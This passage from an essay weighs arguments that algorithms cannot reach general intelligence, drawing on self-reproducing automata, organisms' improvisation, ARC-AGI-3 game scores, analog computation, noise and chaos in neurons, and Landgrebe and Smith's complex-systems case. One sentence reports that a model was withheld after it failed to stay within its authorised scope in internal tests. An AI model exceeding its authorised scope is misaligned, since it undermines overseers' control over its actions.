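The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine long before *Life Itself* appeared. He worked on it from the late 1940s, and an edited version came out in 1966, after his death. The machine is a pattern in a cellular automaton whose squares can each be in one of 29 states. Its main part is a universal constructor, which can build any machine on the grid if it has a description of that machine and enough supplies.

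A machine that builds itself seems to need a description of itself that contains a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description twice. First the constructor follows it as instructions to build a new constructor, copier and control unit. Then the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it and gives the duplicate to the new machine, so the description never has to describe itself. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide, although von Neumann had the idea before anyone knew DNA's structure.

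The pattern is a good counterexample to the claim that software cannot contain a machine that makes its own reader. Its constructor reads the description and follows it to build another constructor. The pattern is a weaker example of autopoiesis, because it copies itself but does not continually replace its own parts, and one wrong square in a bad place could stop it for good.

Von Neumann's machine also had a designer. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and his colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could appear without one. They started with a large pool of short programs made of random bytes, most of which did nothing useful. The language was a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language, with instructions that let a program read and overwrite its own text. Their procedure repeated the same few steps:

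1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the result as a single program, which may alter either half.
3. Cut it in two and return both halves to the pool.

Self-copying programs tended to arise and spread through the pool, even though nothing in the procedure rewarded a program for copying itself. When a copier meets another program, it can overwrite that program with a copy of itself, leaving two copiers. Copiers also arose when the researchers turned off random mutation, because the programs altered one another enough without it. In one very minimal language, self-copying programs were possible, but none had appeared by the time the researchers published.

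The experiment makes it hard to argue that self-copying needs a designer's plan, though the researchers chose a language in which copying was fairly easy. Neither they nor von Neumann produced a program that makes the machine it runs on. The rules of von Neumann's grid stay fixed whatever the pattern does, and the programs in the pool run on a processor that other people make, power and repair, and that would keep working if every copier vanished. A cell has no such support, because it has to keep making the molecules that read its DNA.

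### Hardware that comes from software

Jaeger builds his case against artificial general intelligence on this difference. He accepts that software can imitate autopoiesis, and cites both von Neumann's automaton and the lambda calculus solution. He argues first that an organism really manufactures itself, whereas an algorithm depends on an environment that someone else provides.

Jaeger's second point, about embodiment, is that hardware and software cannot be separated in a cell. Engineers separate them in computers so that one machine can run many programs. Genes are a little like software, and the enzymes that read them are a little like hardware. But the cell makes those enzymes by reading genes, and they work only after folding in an interior that the whole cell maintains. It is as if the tape of a Turing machine produced the reading head. He thinks putting an algorithm in a robot does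 not remove the separation, because engineers still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

This accurately describes cells and present computers. Jaeger infers that a cell is no longer formally equivalent to a Turing machine. He is right if he means that a cell is not physically built like one. But the lack of a line between hardware and software does not show that no Turing machine could compute what a cell does, since a simulation can represent both the genes and the machinery that reads them as data and let each change the other. Jaeger relies on Rosen, Louie and the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr for the claim that any simulation must be incomplete, so the problem with Rosen's proof affects at least part of his case.

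Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that consciousness depends on a body's self-organised metabolism and not on abstract computation, though they allow that people could build a conscious artefact. Even if they are right, software without consciousness could still do a great deal of intellectual work.

### Goals of one's own

Jaeger's more distinctive conclusion is that an algorithm's goals always come from outside it, however indirectly. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, and nobody assigned it that task. A bacterium swims toward food because it needs food to survive. An algorithm has nothing comparable at stake, because its owner can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs. On Jaeger's account, even a large language model has the goal its makers gave it, which is to find patterns in text and use them to complete more text.

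He then argues that a system without goals of its own cannot have general intelligence. This follows partly from his definition, which requires setting one's own goals as well as abilities such as reasoning, learning and using common sense. People who define AGI by the work a machine can do would not accept that requirement without evidence that some of the work depends on the machine setting its own goals.

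The origin of a goal often makes no difference to how well a system pursues it. A chess program plays well even though its programmers gave it the goal of winning. Jaeger himself says that algorithms outperform people at chess, Go, complicated planning and some long mathematical proofs. People who are assigned a goal can also set smaller ones. An engineer whose employer asks for a cheaper bridge will set dozens of goals that the employer never mentioned. Jaeger would probably say that she can do this because she can make sense of an ill-defined problem, but that argument does not depend on whether her body makes its own enzymes.

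An organism's goals still differ from a program's in what happens after failure. A bacterium that fails at its main goal dies, while a chess program that loses can start another game. This difference may be a good reason to say that only the bacterium has goals "of its own", and it might affect how a system behaves when nobody gives it a task. But we can't infer from it how difficult a task the system can manage when someone does.

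Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, treats intelligence and agency as different things. Bacteria and slime moulds look after their own survival with no capacity for rational thought, and he fears that simple machines that gather energy and reproduce could become dangerous long before any machine is superintelligent. He points out that intelligence does not by itself motivate behaviour, and he considers an intelligence explosion biologically implausible because he sees no account of how a tool would become a free agent. But a machine could help design a better machine without becoming a free agent, because its owners could give it that job.

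## Whether organisms improvise in ways no algorithm can

Some biologists think that no program can work out what matters in a problem. An engineer asked to design a cheaper bridge has to do this before she can calculate anything. Their argument starts from the fact that people and animals keep finding new uses for ordinary things.

### New uses for an engine block

The American psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" in the 1960s for what an organism's surroundings offer it, whether helpful or harmful. A step affords climbing, and a locked door is an obstacle to someone who wants to go in. Affordances depend on the organism as well as the object, so a step that affords climbing to a person does not afford it to a fish.

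Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that affordances put artificial general intelligence out of reach of any algorithm. People use a screwdriver to tighten screws, but also to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody could deduce the coconut from the papers, because a paperweight needs only to be heavy. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

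1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. An algorithm works only within a set of possibilities that its program defines in advance, directly or by implication.
3. Organisms find and exploit uses that nobody has listed.
4. Organisms therefore do something that no algorithm can do.

Roli and colleagues count programs that never stop as algorithms, so they avoid the objection to Rosen's argument, that it considered only calculations that finish. They compare a program to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways that all follow from their shape. But with sticky tape and a cutter, a child can join the bricks anywhere and cut them into any shape, and nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be.

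They also imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it would have no way of knowing that this matters, or that pushing the block to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. A programmer could tell it that the block has sharp corners, that sharp corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable, but then this use of the block would already be in the program.

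### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues built their 2024 argument on the problem that a robot doesn't know which facts are relevant. They borrow the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem is well defined, with a starting point, a goal and a fixed set of moves, as in chess. In a large world, such as a forest or an office, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to decide what the problem is before it can apply any rule. They call this "relevance realization". They hold that every organism does it, even a bacterium, and that a program only ever operates in a small world.

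One example is a puzzle that Roli and colleagues found in the coffee room of a mathematics department. It looks like algebra, but each answer is the number of closed loops in the printed digits, so 86 would give three. Counting loops in a picture is easy to program. The hard part is realizing that the answer depends on the digits' shapes rather than their values.

A program could search for the features that matter, but the search needs limits. Choosing the limits is another problem of relevance, which needs another search, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues add that rules of thumb don't help, because anyone using one must already have recognised the kind of situation it suits.

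This regress stops if something at the bottom works without anyone having chosen it. A bacterium, for example, swims toward food and away from poison because of a mechanism that evolved by trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues describe its behaviour as a habit with very little flexibility. If a fixed mechanism can realize relevance, a program could have one too. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that food matters to the bacterium, while nothing matters to a program. That may be true, but the regress was supposed to show that a program cannot pick out what is relevant to *any* goal, including one that somebody gave it.

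### Lists and procedures

The argument about engine blocks is weakest where it goes from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". Nobody can list all the even numbers either, but a short program can generate as many as anyone wants.

No program can generate certain collections, such as the set of all Turing machines that never stop. If a program could eventually print the number of every such machine and nothing else, you could solve the halting problem by running any machine alongside it and waiting until either the machine stopped or the program printed its number. To show that no program can generate the uses of a screwdriver, someone would need a proof like Turing's, but Roli and colleagues offer only examples.

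They also say that an object's uses may be finite but impossible to know in advance. But every finite collection has a program that generates it, even if nobody knows which program. So uses that can't be known in advance can still be computable.

Roli and colleagues would probably answer that the uses don't form a fixed collection. In their account, an organism's goals, actions and affordances keep creating one another, so some future uses don't exist yet. But a program doesn't need a list of future uses. It can respond to an object when it encounters one, just as a chess program responds to positions that nobody has listed.

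Roli and colleagues would call the chess positions mere combinations, because the rules of chess imply them all. The laws of physics might similarly imply every way of cutting a LEGO brick. A simulation that represented the plastic as fine grains instead of whole bricks could include the tape and the cutter, and its programmers would not have to define uses for the resulting pieces. This assumes that the physics is computable. Roli and colleagues would dispute that, but they can't assume the physics is uncomputable in an argument meant to prove it.

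In their conclusion they compare their claim to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They accept that a modeler can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed, but say there will always be more to add. This is weaker than claiming that organisms find uses no program can find, because even if every program misses some use, each use could still be found by some program. A crow finds only a finite number of uses in its lifetime, so some program could produce them all. People might be unable to write that program beforehand, but that would be a limit on programmers rather than on algorithms.

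### The same test for a brain

A human brain also has a limited number of neurons, and it receives information about the world through a fixed set of sense organs. If fixed senses do not confine people to a small world, then a fixed input format, such as a camera's, is not enough to confine a robot to one.

Jaeger and colleagues write that no "limited being" could construct a universal formal theory of relevance. They are probably right, but organisms manage without one. They count a bacterium as successful when it follows a trail of sugar, even though they note that the trail does not always lead to food. It is unfair to require an algorithm to capture relevance completely when organisms only have to do well enough.

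Ordinary programs can rewrite their own rules, as the self-copying programs in Agüera y Arcas's experiment did. This counts against the possible argument that an organism's possibilities change as it rebuilds itself, while a program's rules stay the same. The processor's basic instructions do stay the same, but so do the laws of chemistry in a brain.

Roli and colleagues are clearly right that animals improvise. They cite Caledonian crows, which solve multi-step problems. Their evidence that this involves something beyond computation is much weaker, and comes partly from how mathematicians describe discovery. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, compared discovery to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. But people are unaware of most of what their brains do, so a sudden insight could be the end of a long search they didn't notice.

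### Whether learning needs a list

Learning systems are the obvious counterexample to the claim that algorithms need their possibilities defined in advance. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why a system that learns would need a list of uses. Another objected to the statement that an AI system's actions never come from "the historicity of internal organization", and suspected that the phrase only meant "memory". The objection is a good one, since a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are a record of its history, and what a trained network does depends on its past as well as its latest input.

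Roli and colleagues anticipated the point about learning. They agree that nobody writes down what a deep network may discover, but say that its designers implicitly define its possibilities by choosing the data and the measure of success. Similarly, they argue that when a program surprises its makers, this shows only that people could not foresee the result, not that the program went beyond its rules.

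This uses "defined in advance" very loosely. Rewarding a robot for opening coconuts doesn't determine whether it will use an engine block, a kerb or a saw. Natural selection also gave animals a measure of success they didn't choose.

The coconut robot can also try the engine block early, rather than moving at random, if it has learned from other objects what hard edges do. Even random moves might open the coconut eventually. Roli and colleagues describe this search as blind luck over an unknown length of time, but a search can be an algorithm even if it is hopelessly slow.

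Other researchers share the concern about affordances but draw the opposite conclusion. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (2022) argues that AI research has focused heavily on sorting objects into categories and too little on what the objects are for. It proposes a formal way to represent their functions, as a step toward AGI.

An online reviewer of the 2024 paper by Jaeger and colleagues objects that their idea of computation is too narrow. The reviewer argues that computation can represent the interplay of goals, actions and affordances if rules can change and many processes can run at once, and concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it goes beyond what a Turing machine can do. The reviewer thus agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that Turing machines can't do everything organisms do. But changing rules and parallel processes don't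 support that conclusion, because a Turing machine can simulate both.

### Four abilities that Jaeger denies to algorithms

Jaeger takes his definition of general intelligence from the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, who lists seven abilities:

- reasoning
- problem solving
- learning
- using common sense
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
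- creating new representations of what one has learned

Jaeger says that only reasoning, problem solving and learning can be properly formalised, and learning only when its content takes the form of explicit statements. That last restriction is doubtful, because a network that learns to recognise faces is an algorithm even though it doesn't learn statements about them.

He argues that common sense has no precise formal definition, because it depends on the situation and the society. But programs can learn things that nobody can define. Nobody has an exact definition of a handwritten 7, yet even the small networks in Zador's experiments could recognise most handwritten 7s. Language models also learn common sense from examples. In 2026 they usually give sensible advice about everyday problems, though they still make mistakes that few people would. The coconut is no longer a good test, because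 the paper is online and a model may have trained on it.

Jaeger writes that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, yet language models can explain puns and ask users to clarify vague requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, a legal AI company, who said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finds unsupported assumptions when it does legal work. This is weak evidence that models can handle ambiguity in professional work, because his comment was part of OpenAI's own launch announcement. Jaeger would call all of this mimicry, because the words mean something only to the user. Even if he is right about meaning, the program has still dealt with the ambiguity.

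Conversation is a poor test of whether a system can set goals and create new representations, because people have already written about almost any goal or idea that comes up. A better test would use unfamiliar tasks without instructions.

### Games without instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

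Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. An AI system gets a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and its goal is to win, and it must find out by experiment what winning involves. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

The score depends on how many moves the player makes. For each completed level, up to a cap, it is

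(moves by a good human player ÷ moves by the AI)².

An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finished only the first of five levels in every game, but did so as efficiently as the human, would score 6.7% overall.

In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40% or less. On 24 July, ARC Prize announced that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000. Astra also scored 99.9% under different conditions.

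The two Astra scores differ because of the harness, the software that controls a model's memory and access to tools. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. According to Live Science, Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels, taking 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

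Memory makes a large difference in these games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of one game when it could keep its past reasoning and condense its record of play. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

The foundation originally decided to report official scores without any harness, because a harness can contain its designer's solutions. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

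The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Both scores are relevant to whether an algorithm can work out an unstated goal, because a harness is an algorithm too. They would be much weaker evidence if people had put the solutions into the harness or the training data. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which reduces this risk, but companies could have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests.

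The scores are good evidence that algorithms can create new representations, unless training of that kind explains most of them. A model that writes notes about an unfamiliar game and then uses them to play is representing what it has learned. The scores are weaker evidence about goals, because the goal of winning comes from the prompt, even though Astra has to discover what counts as winning.

AI systems sometimes go beyond the goals people give them. Live Science reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that a program can choose steps nobody asked for, but not that it has needs of its own, which Jaeger requires.

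### Whether the games are still a small world

Jaeger and colleagues could fairly call each of these games a small world. Programmers wrote all the rules, and the foundation's software maps levels as graphs, in which each point is a state of the game and each arrow is a move. For the first level of one game, it calculated that a player moving at random has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used graphs to explore an early set of six games, with up to 96,000 steps allowed in a single private game. Nobody could map a kitchen completely in this way. According to Live Science, ARC Prize's organisers also noted that closed and predictable puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

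But the games are small worlds mainly to their designers. Jaeger writes that nothing in an algorithm's small world is ever hidden from it, whereas the rules of these games are hidden from Astra, as they are from a person looking at the same grid. The grid's format is fixed, but it allows 16^4096 different pictures, a number with almost 5,000 digits, so knowing the format tells the player very little. If people need relevance realization to win, a program can apparently do the same job without being alive. If they don't, then learning an unfamiliar game from scratch doesn't require it, and it becomes less clear which tasks do.

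A test in the physical world would be fairer to both sides. Roli and colleagues describe someone who stops a ceiling leak with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and held in place with tape. They say a robot cannot connect several steps of this kind unless its program already contains what it needs to infer them. Researchers could test this by having robots stop leaks in strangers' garages with whatever was there, including products that went on sale after the robots' training ended. Regular success with unfamiliar objects would be strong evidence against the claim, while repeated failure where people succeeded would be some evidence for it, provided the robots had good cameras, hands and training.

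Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new use. If Roli and colleagues could say after every success that the use was implicit in the robot's training, no observation could count against their argument. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of an organism from a real one, and that their argument might then be "of no practical importance". They still prefer their account of organisms, partly because it also covers how living things maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the account, but it doesn't suggest that the robot would fail.

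## What continuous quantities, noise and chaos do to a simulation

Other arguments against simulating a brain are based on its physics. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value within a range, while a digital computer stores each value with a limited number of digits. Tiny errors can also grow until the simulated neurons fire at different times from the real ones. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can calculate. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith rely on some of the same difficulties in a book arguing that human-level AI is impossible.

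### Numbers with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, worked out what a neural network could compute if its numbers really had unlimited precision. Each artificial neuron in their model has an activation between 0 and 1, which changes at every step:

xᵢ(t + 1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ ).

The x's are activations, the u's are inputs of 0 or 1, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ turns any negative number into 0 and any number above 1 into 1, and leaves other numbers unchanged. If all the weights are fractions, such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. But a single irrational weight can let a network compute more than a Turing machine, if no program could generate that weight's digits.

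The halting problem shows how. Suppose one weight is a decimal whose nth digit is 7 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops, and 0 if it never does. To read the first digit of a number x, the network calculates

d = σ(10x − 6).

If x begins 0.7, then 10x is at least 7 and d is 1. If x begins 0.0, then 10x is less than 1 and d is 0. The network then replaces x with 10x − 7d, which removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left. After n rounds it has the answer for the nth machine, and no Turing machine can compute that answer for every n.

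Siegelmann and Sontag generalized this trick. They described a network of about 1,000 neurons that can read and run an infinite list of circuits, one for each input length, stored in a single weight. With enough time, such networks can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including uncomputable ones.

The network looks up these answers instead of computing them, so the weight must already contain them. *The Power of Analogue-digital Machines* attributes this objection to the logician Martin Davis, who argued that a machine can pass Turing's limit only if it receives uncomputable information, and that nobody could certify that it had done so. A weight that no engineer could make might occur in nature. A weight chosen at random would almost certainly have uncomputable digits, but they wouldn't encode the answers to any particular question.

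A simulation that runs for a finite time also needs only finitely many of the extra digits. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a network running for T steps needs only about cT binary digits in each number, where c is a constant that depends on the network. For 80 years in steps of a millisecond, with c equal to 1, each number would need about 2.5 trillion bits, or about 300 gigabytes. No one could build a simulation of a brain with that much precision.

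### What noise does to the extra power

Neurons are much less precise than this. The channels in their membranes open and close partly at random, and a signal that reaches a synapse often fails to cross it. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, added noise to networks like Siegelmann and Sontag's. After every step, the noise moves the network at random from its intended state to another. The network counts as correct if its probability of giving the right answer stays above one half by some fixed margin.

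Even a tiny amount of noise of the usual kinds reduces these networks to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can tell whether a string of any length has an even number of 1s, because it needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". But it can't tell whether the string has as many 0s as 1s, because it would have to track the difference between the two counts, which can exceed any fixed number of states. The result also holds for networks of spiking neurons, even with unlimited time and infinitely precise weights.

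In the decimal example, suppose noise shifts x by one part in a thousand. Each round multiplies the shift by ten, so after three rounds it is as large as the digits the network reads. More generally, noise makes neighbouring states hard to tell apart, so a network whose activations stay between 0 and 1 has only a limited number of distinguishable states.

Some kinds of noise have an even stronger effect, including the Gaussian noise that Maass and Sontag considered, in which large disturbances are rare but always possible. A network with this noise cannot reliably identify whether strings of arbitrary length begin with a 0, because it might lose the stored first digit at any step. Siegelmann herself later co-wrote *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003), which extends the finite-automaton limit to a wide class of noisy analog machines.

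Brains can still be powerful despite these limits. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. Noisy parts can also compute reliably over runs of practical length. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) includes a proof that analog logic gates can compute reliably with little extra hardware, provided the noise stays below a threshold.

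The theorems cover networks that change in discrete steps. Real neurons change continuously, but the same reasoning probably applies to them. If noise constantly scrambles the later digits of a voltage, the brain cannot use those digits for anything it does reliably. A simulation can then drop them and imitate the noise with random numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledged that the infinite precision they assumed might be irrelevant to human cognition, since researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices.

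### How quickly errors grow

Dropping digits would still matter if small errors changed what the brain did next. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially. While the error is small, it follows

error at time t = starting error × 2^(t/D),

where D is the time the error takes to double. Suppose a simulation starts with an error of one part in a million, and that D is 10 milliseconds. After 100 milliseconds the error has doubled ten times and is about 0.1%. After another 100 milliseconds it is as large as the quantity itself.

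More precise measurements extend a prediction only slightly. If errors double every 10 milliseconds, measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds only another 200 milliseconds, and predicting a full second would require about 30 correct decimal places. The 10 milliseconds is only an illustration. A different doubling time would change these periods, but each millionfold improvement in precision would still add only a fixed amount of time.

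An experiment on rats suggests that errors spread quickly in the cortex. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. They estimated that one added spike in one neuron led to about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes at the next stage and almost 22,000 at the one after. Inhibition keeps the total from growing this way, but the exact pattern of firing soon changes.

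Random events constantly add and remove spikes in a living brain. London and colleagues therefore inferred that the cortex cannot depend on the exact timing of individual spikes unless large, sudden bursts of input override the noise. They found such bursts very rarely, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes carries the information.

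Other experiments make this less certain. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in the barrel cortex of mice that were touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-scale windows after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as is theoretically possible. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* notes that rodents can detect a burst of spikes that an experimenter triggers in a single cortical neuron. A single cell can therefore sometimes affect behaviour. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* describes the choice between spike counts and spike times as still under debate.

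The disagreement affects how much precision a simulation needs, but neither position requires infinite precision. If the mouse's neurons respond to a touch at the same moment on every trial, noise in its brain doesn't disrupt that timing, and a program accurate to a fraction of a millisecond could reproduce it. If the timing differs on every trial, the program doesn't have to match it.

The model network in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* is an example of the second case. Adding a very small amount of noise noticeably shifted its spike times but made almost no difference to how accurately it represented its input. Thirty times as much noise produced a very different pattern of spikes but only modestly larger errors. A network's results can therefore be stable even when its spikes are sensitive to noise. This network was designed, though, so it doesn't show that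 the cortex works the same way.

### One brain's future and its usual behaviour

A simulation of a particular brain would soon diverge from the original, even if it began with excellent measurements. But if the brain itself could start twice from the same state, those two runs would also diverge, because different random events would occur in each. It therefore makes no sense to require the simulation to match the brain more closely than the brain's two runs would match each other.

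Whole brain emulation requires a simulation that behaves like the original person, but it doesn't require predicting exactly what that person will do. Suppose a woman usually orders coffee and occasionally orders tea. A simulation that behaved like her would order coffee about as often as she does and for similar reasons, though perhaps on different days, so it might not predict what she will order next Tuesday. Similarly, weather models can produce a realistic winter even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a certain day two months from now.

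Even in a chaotic system, errors in a simulation's rules can do harm. An error in the starting state usually sends the simulation down a different but equally typical path, whereas an error in the rules acts at every moment. If all the simulated synapses were slightly too strong, for instance, the whole network might go into a seizure. An emulation would need accurate measurements of the lasting features that shape a person's behaviour, even if it could ignore the precise voltage of a neuron at a given moment.

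### Penrose's uncomputable physics

All of this assumes that the underlying physics is computable, which Penrose denied in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued from Gödel's theorem that a mathematician, given a consistent set of formal rules, can see the truth of a statement that the rules cannot prove, so her understanding cannot come from following those rules or any others. Since known physics seems computable, he looked for a non-computable process in a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

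The usual objection to the first step is that the mathematician sees only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and this conditional claim can be proved from the rules. To know that the statement is true, she would have to know that the rules are consistent. It is hard to see how anyone could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a brain. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the rules that describe their thinking might be inconsistent.

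Physicists also doubt that quantum states could last long enough in a warm, wet brain. In 2000, Max Tegmark calculated that they would disappear from microtubules in less than a trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. Even longer-lasting states would not put the brain beyond computation, because a Turing machine can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often very slowly. Penrose needs a new, uncomputable law of physics, and no experiment has found one. Siegelmann and Sontag suggested that analog networks could compute things a Turing machine cannot without new physics, but the results on noise make that unlikely for a brain.

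### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe runs an AI software company and trained in medicine and biochemistry, and Smith is a philosopher. They published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, called its master argument original. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critical response by a computer scientist at Smith's own university, sets the argument out in eight steps. In a shorter form, it runs:

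1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict a complex system's behaviour well enough for engineering.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is AI that surpasses people.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one with properties such as chaos, a constant supply of energy from outside, and parts whose interactions depend on their context. Such a system can also change in kind over time, so its past averages are a poor guide to its future. They contrast it with a "logic system", such as a computer program or a controlled nuclear reactor, whose behavior engineers can predict.

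Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model reliably enough for technology. Rapaport is willing to grant that the brain is complex in this sense, but he notes that the definition comes close to assuming the conclusion. He also found that a textbook they cite calls complex systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the word refers to processes that run in nature, not algorithms in a computer. Even if they are right, it remains open whether thinking has to be complex in their sense just because the brain is.

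Rapaport objects mainly to Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no method of modelling is possible, which he distinguishes from the claim that no method is known. They compare their result to the halting problem, but Turing proved his result by showing that a program that solved the problem would lead to a contradiction, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They support their claim that no future mathematics will help by citing the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that the hunter-gatherer ancestors of Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

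Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they state that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". The doubling formula shows why this is true of a chaotic system's exact future, but an approximation can still get the system's typical behaviour right. In the case of turbulence, one of their own examples, engineers can't predict every eddy behind a wing, but they can calculate the average drag well enough to design an aircraft. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with cognition, Landgrebe and Smith answered that the brain's blood flow is turbulent and that its electric currents spread in a similar way. Even if that is so, a model of the brain might need only the averages of these processes.

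Rapaport also accuses them of demanding perfection. He argues that every model leaves things out, and often has to. A balloonist who tried to follow each atom of the gas would never manage to fly. People drive cars and hold conversations with very incomplete knowledge, so it is unclear why a machine would need more complete knowledge.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say that we cannot model a complex system such as a foraging parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error, and that we have no idea how to emulate its intelligence "at any level of exactness". They attribute this to a limit on human mathematical ability, which they say can describe only regularities. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it does not show that emulation is impossible, only that we don't know how to do it. That limit might not apply to machine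 learning, since a program can find a model that no person could have written down.

### Why the argument needs emulation

Suppose that Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can emulate a brain. Let A stand for "someone builds human-level AI" and E for "someone emulates a brain". Their argument has the form

if A, then E; not E; therefore not A.

Without the first premise, we can't conclude anything about A from "not E". Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which ignores rockets. He adds that human abilities cover a wide range, and that a machine only needs to fall within that range, by any method.

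Landgrebe and Smith might repair the argument with another of their claims, that engineers can build a device to a specification only if they have a model that predicts its behaviour. It would follow that no one could engineer an intelligent machine by any route, because the machine would itself be complex. But engineers often work without such a model. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that no mathematical model describes how friction between tyre and road slows a car, and manufacturers rely on testing their tyres instead. Developers of neural networks also rely on testing, because they can't calculate in advance everything a trained network will be able to do.

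Landgrebe and Smith's view of language shows the risk of arguing from the lack of a model. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they wrote that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. They later explained that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe. Chess also has more possible games than there are stars, and programs play it well. ChatGPT appeared a few months after their book, and language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith replied that ChatGPT had changed nothing, because such programs don't understand what they read or write. Rapaport agrees that they don't, but the book's claim was about whether the responses would be appropriate.

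## What a copy of a nervous system must include, and what has been copied

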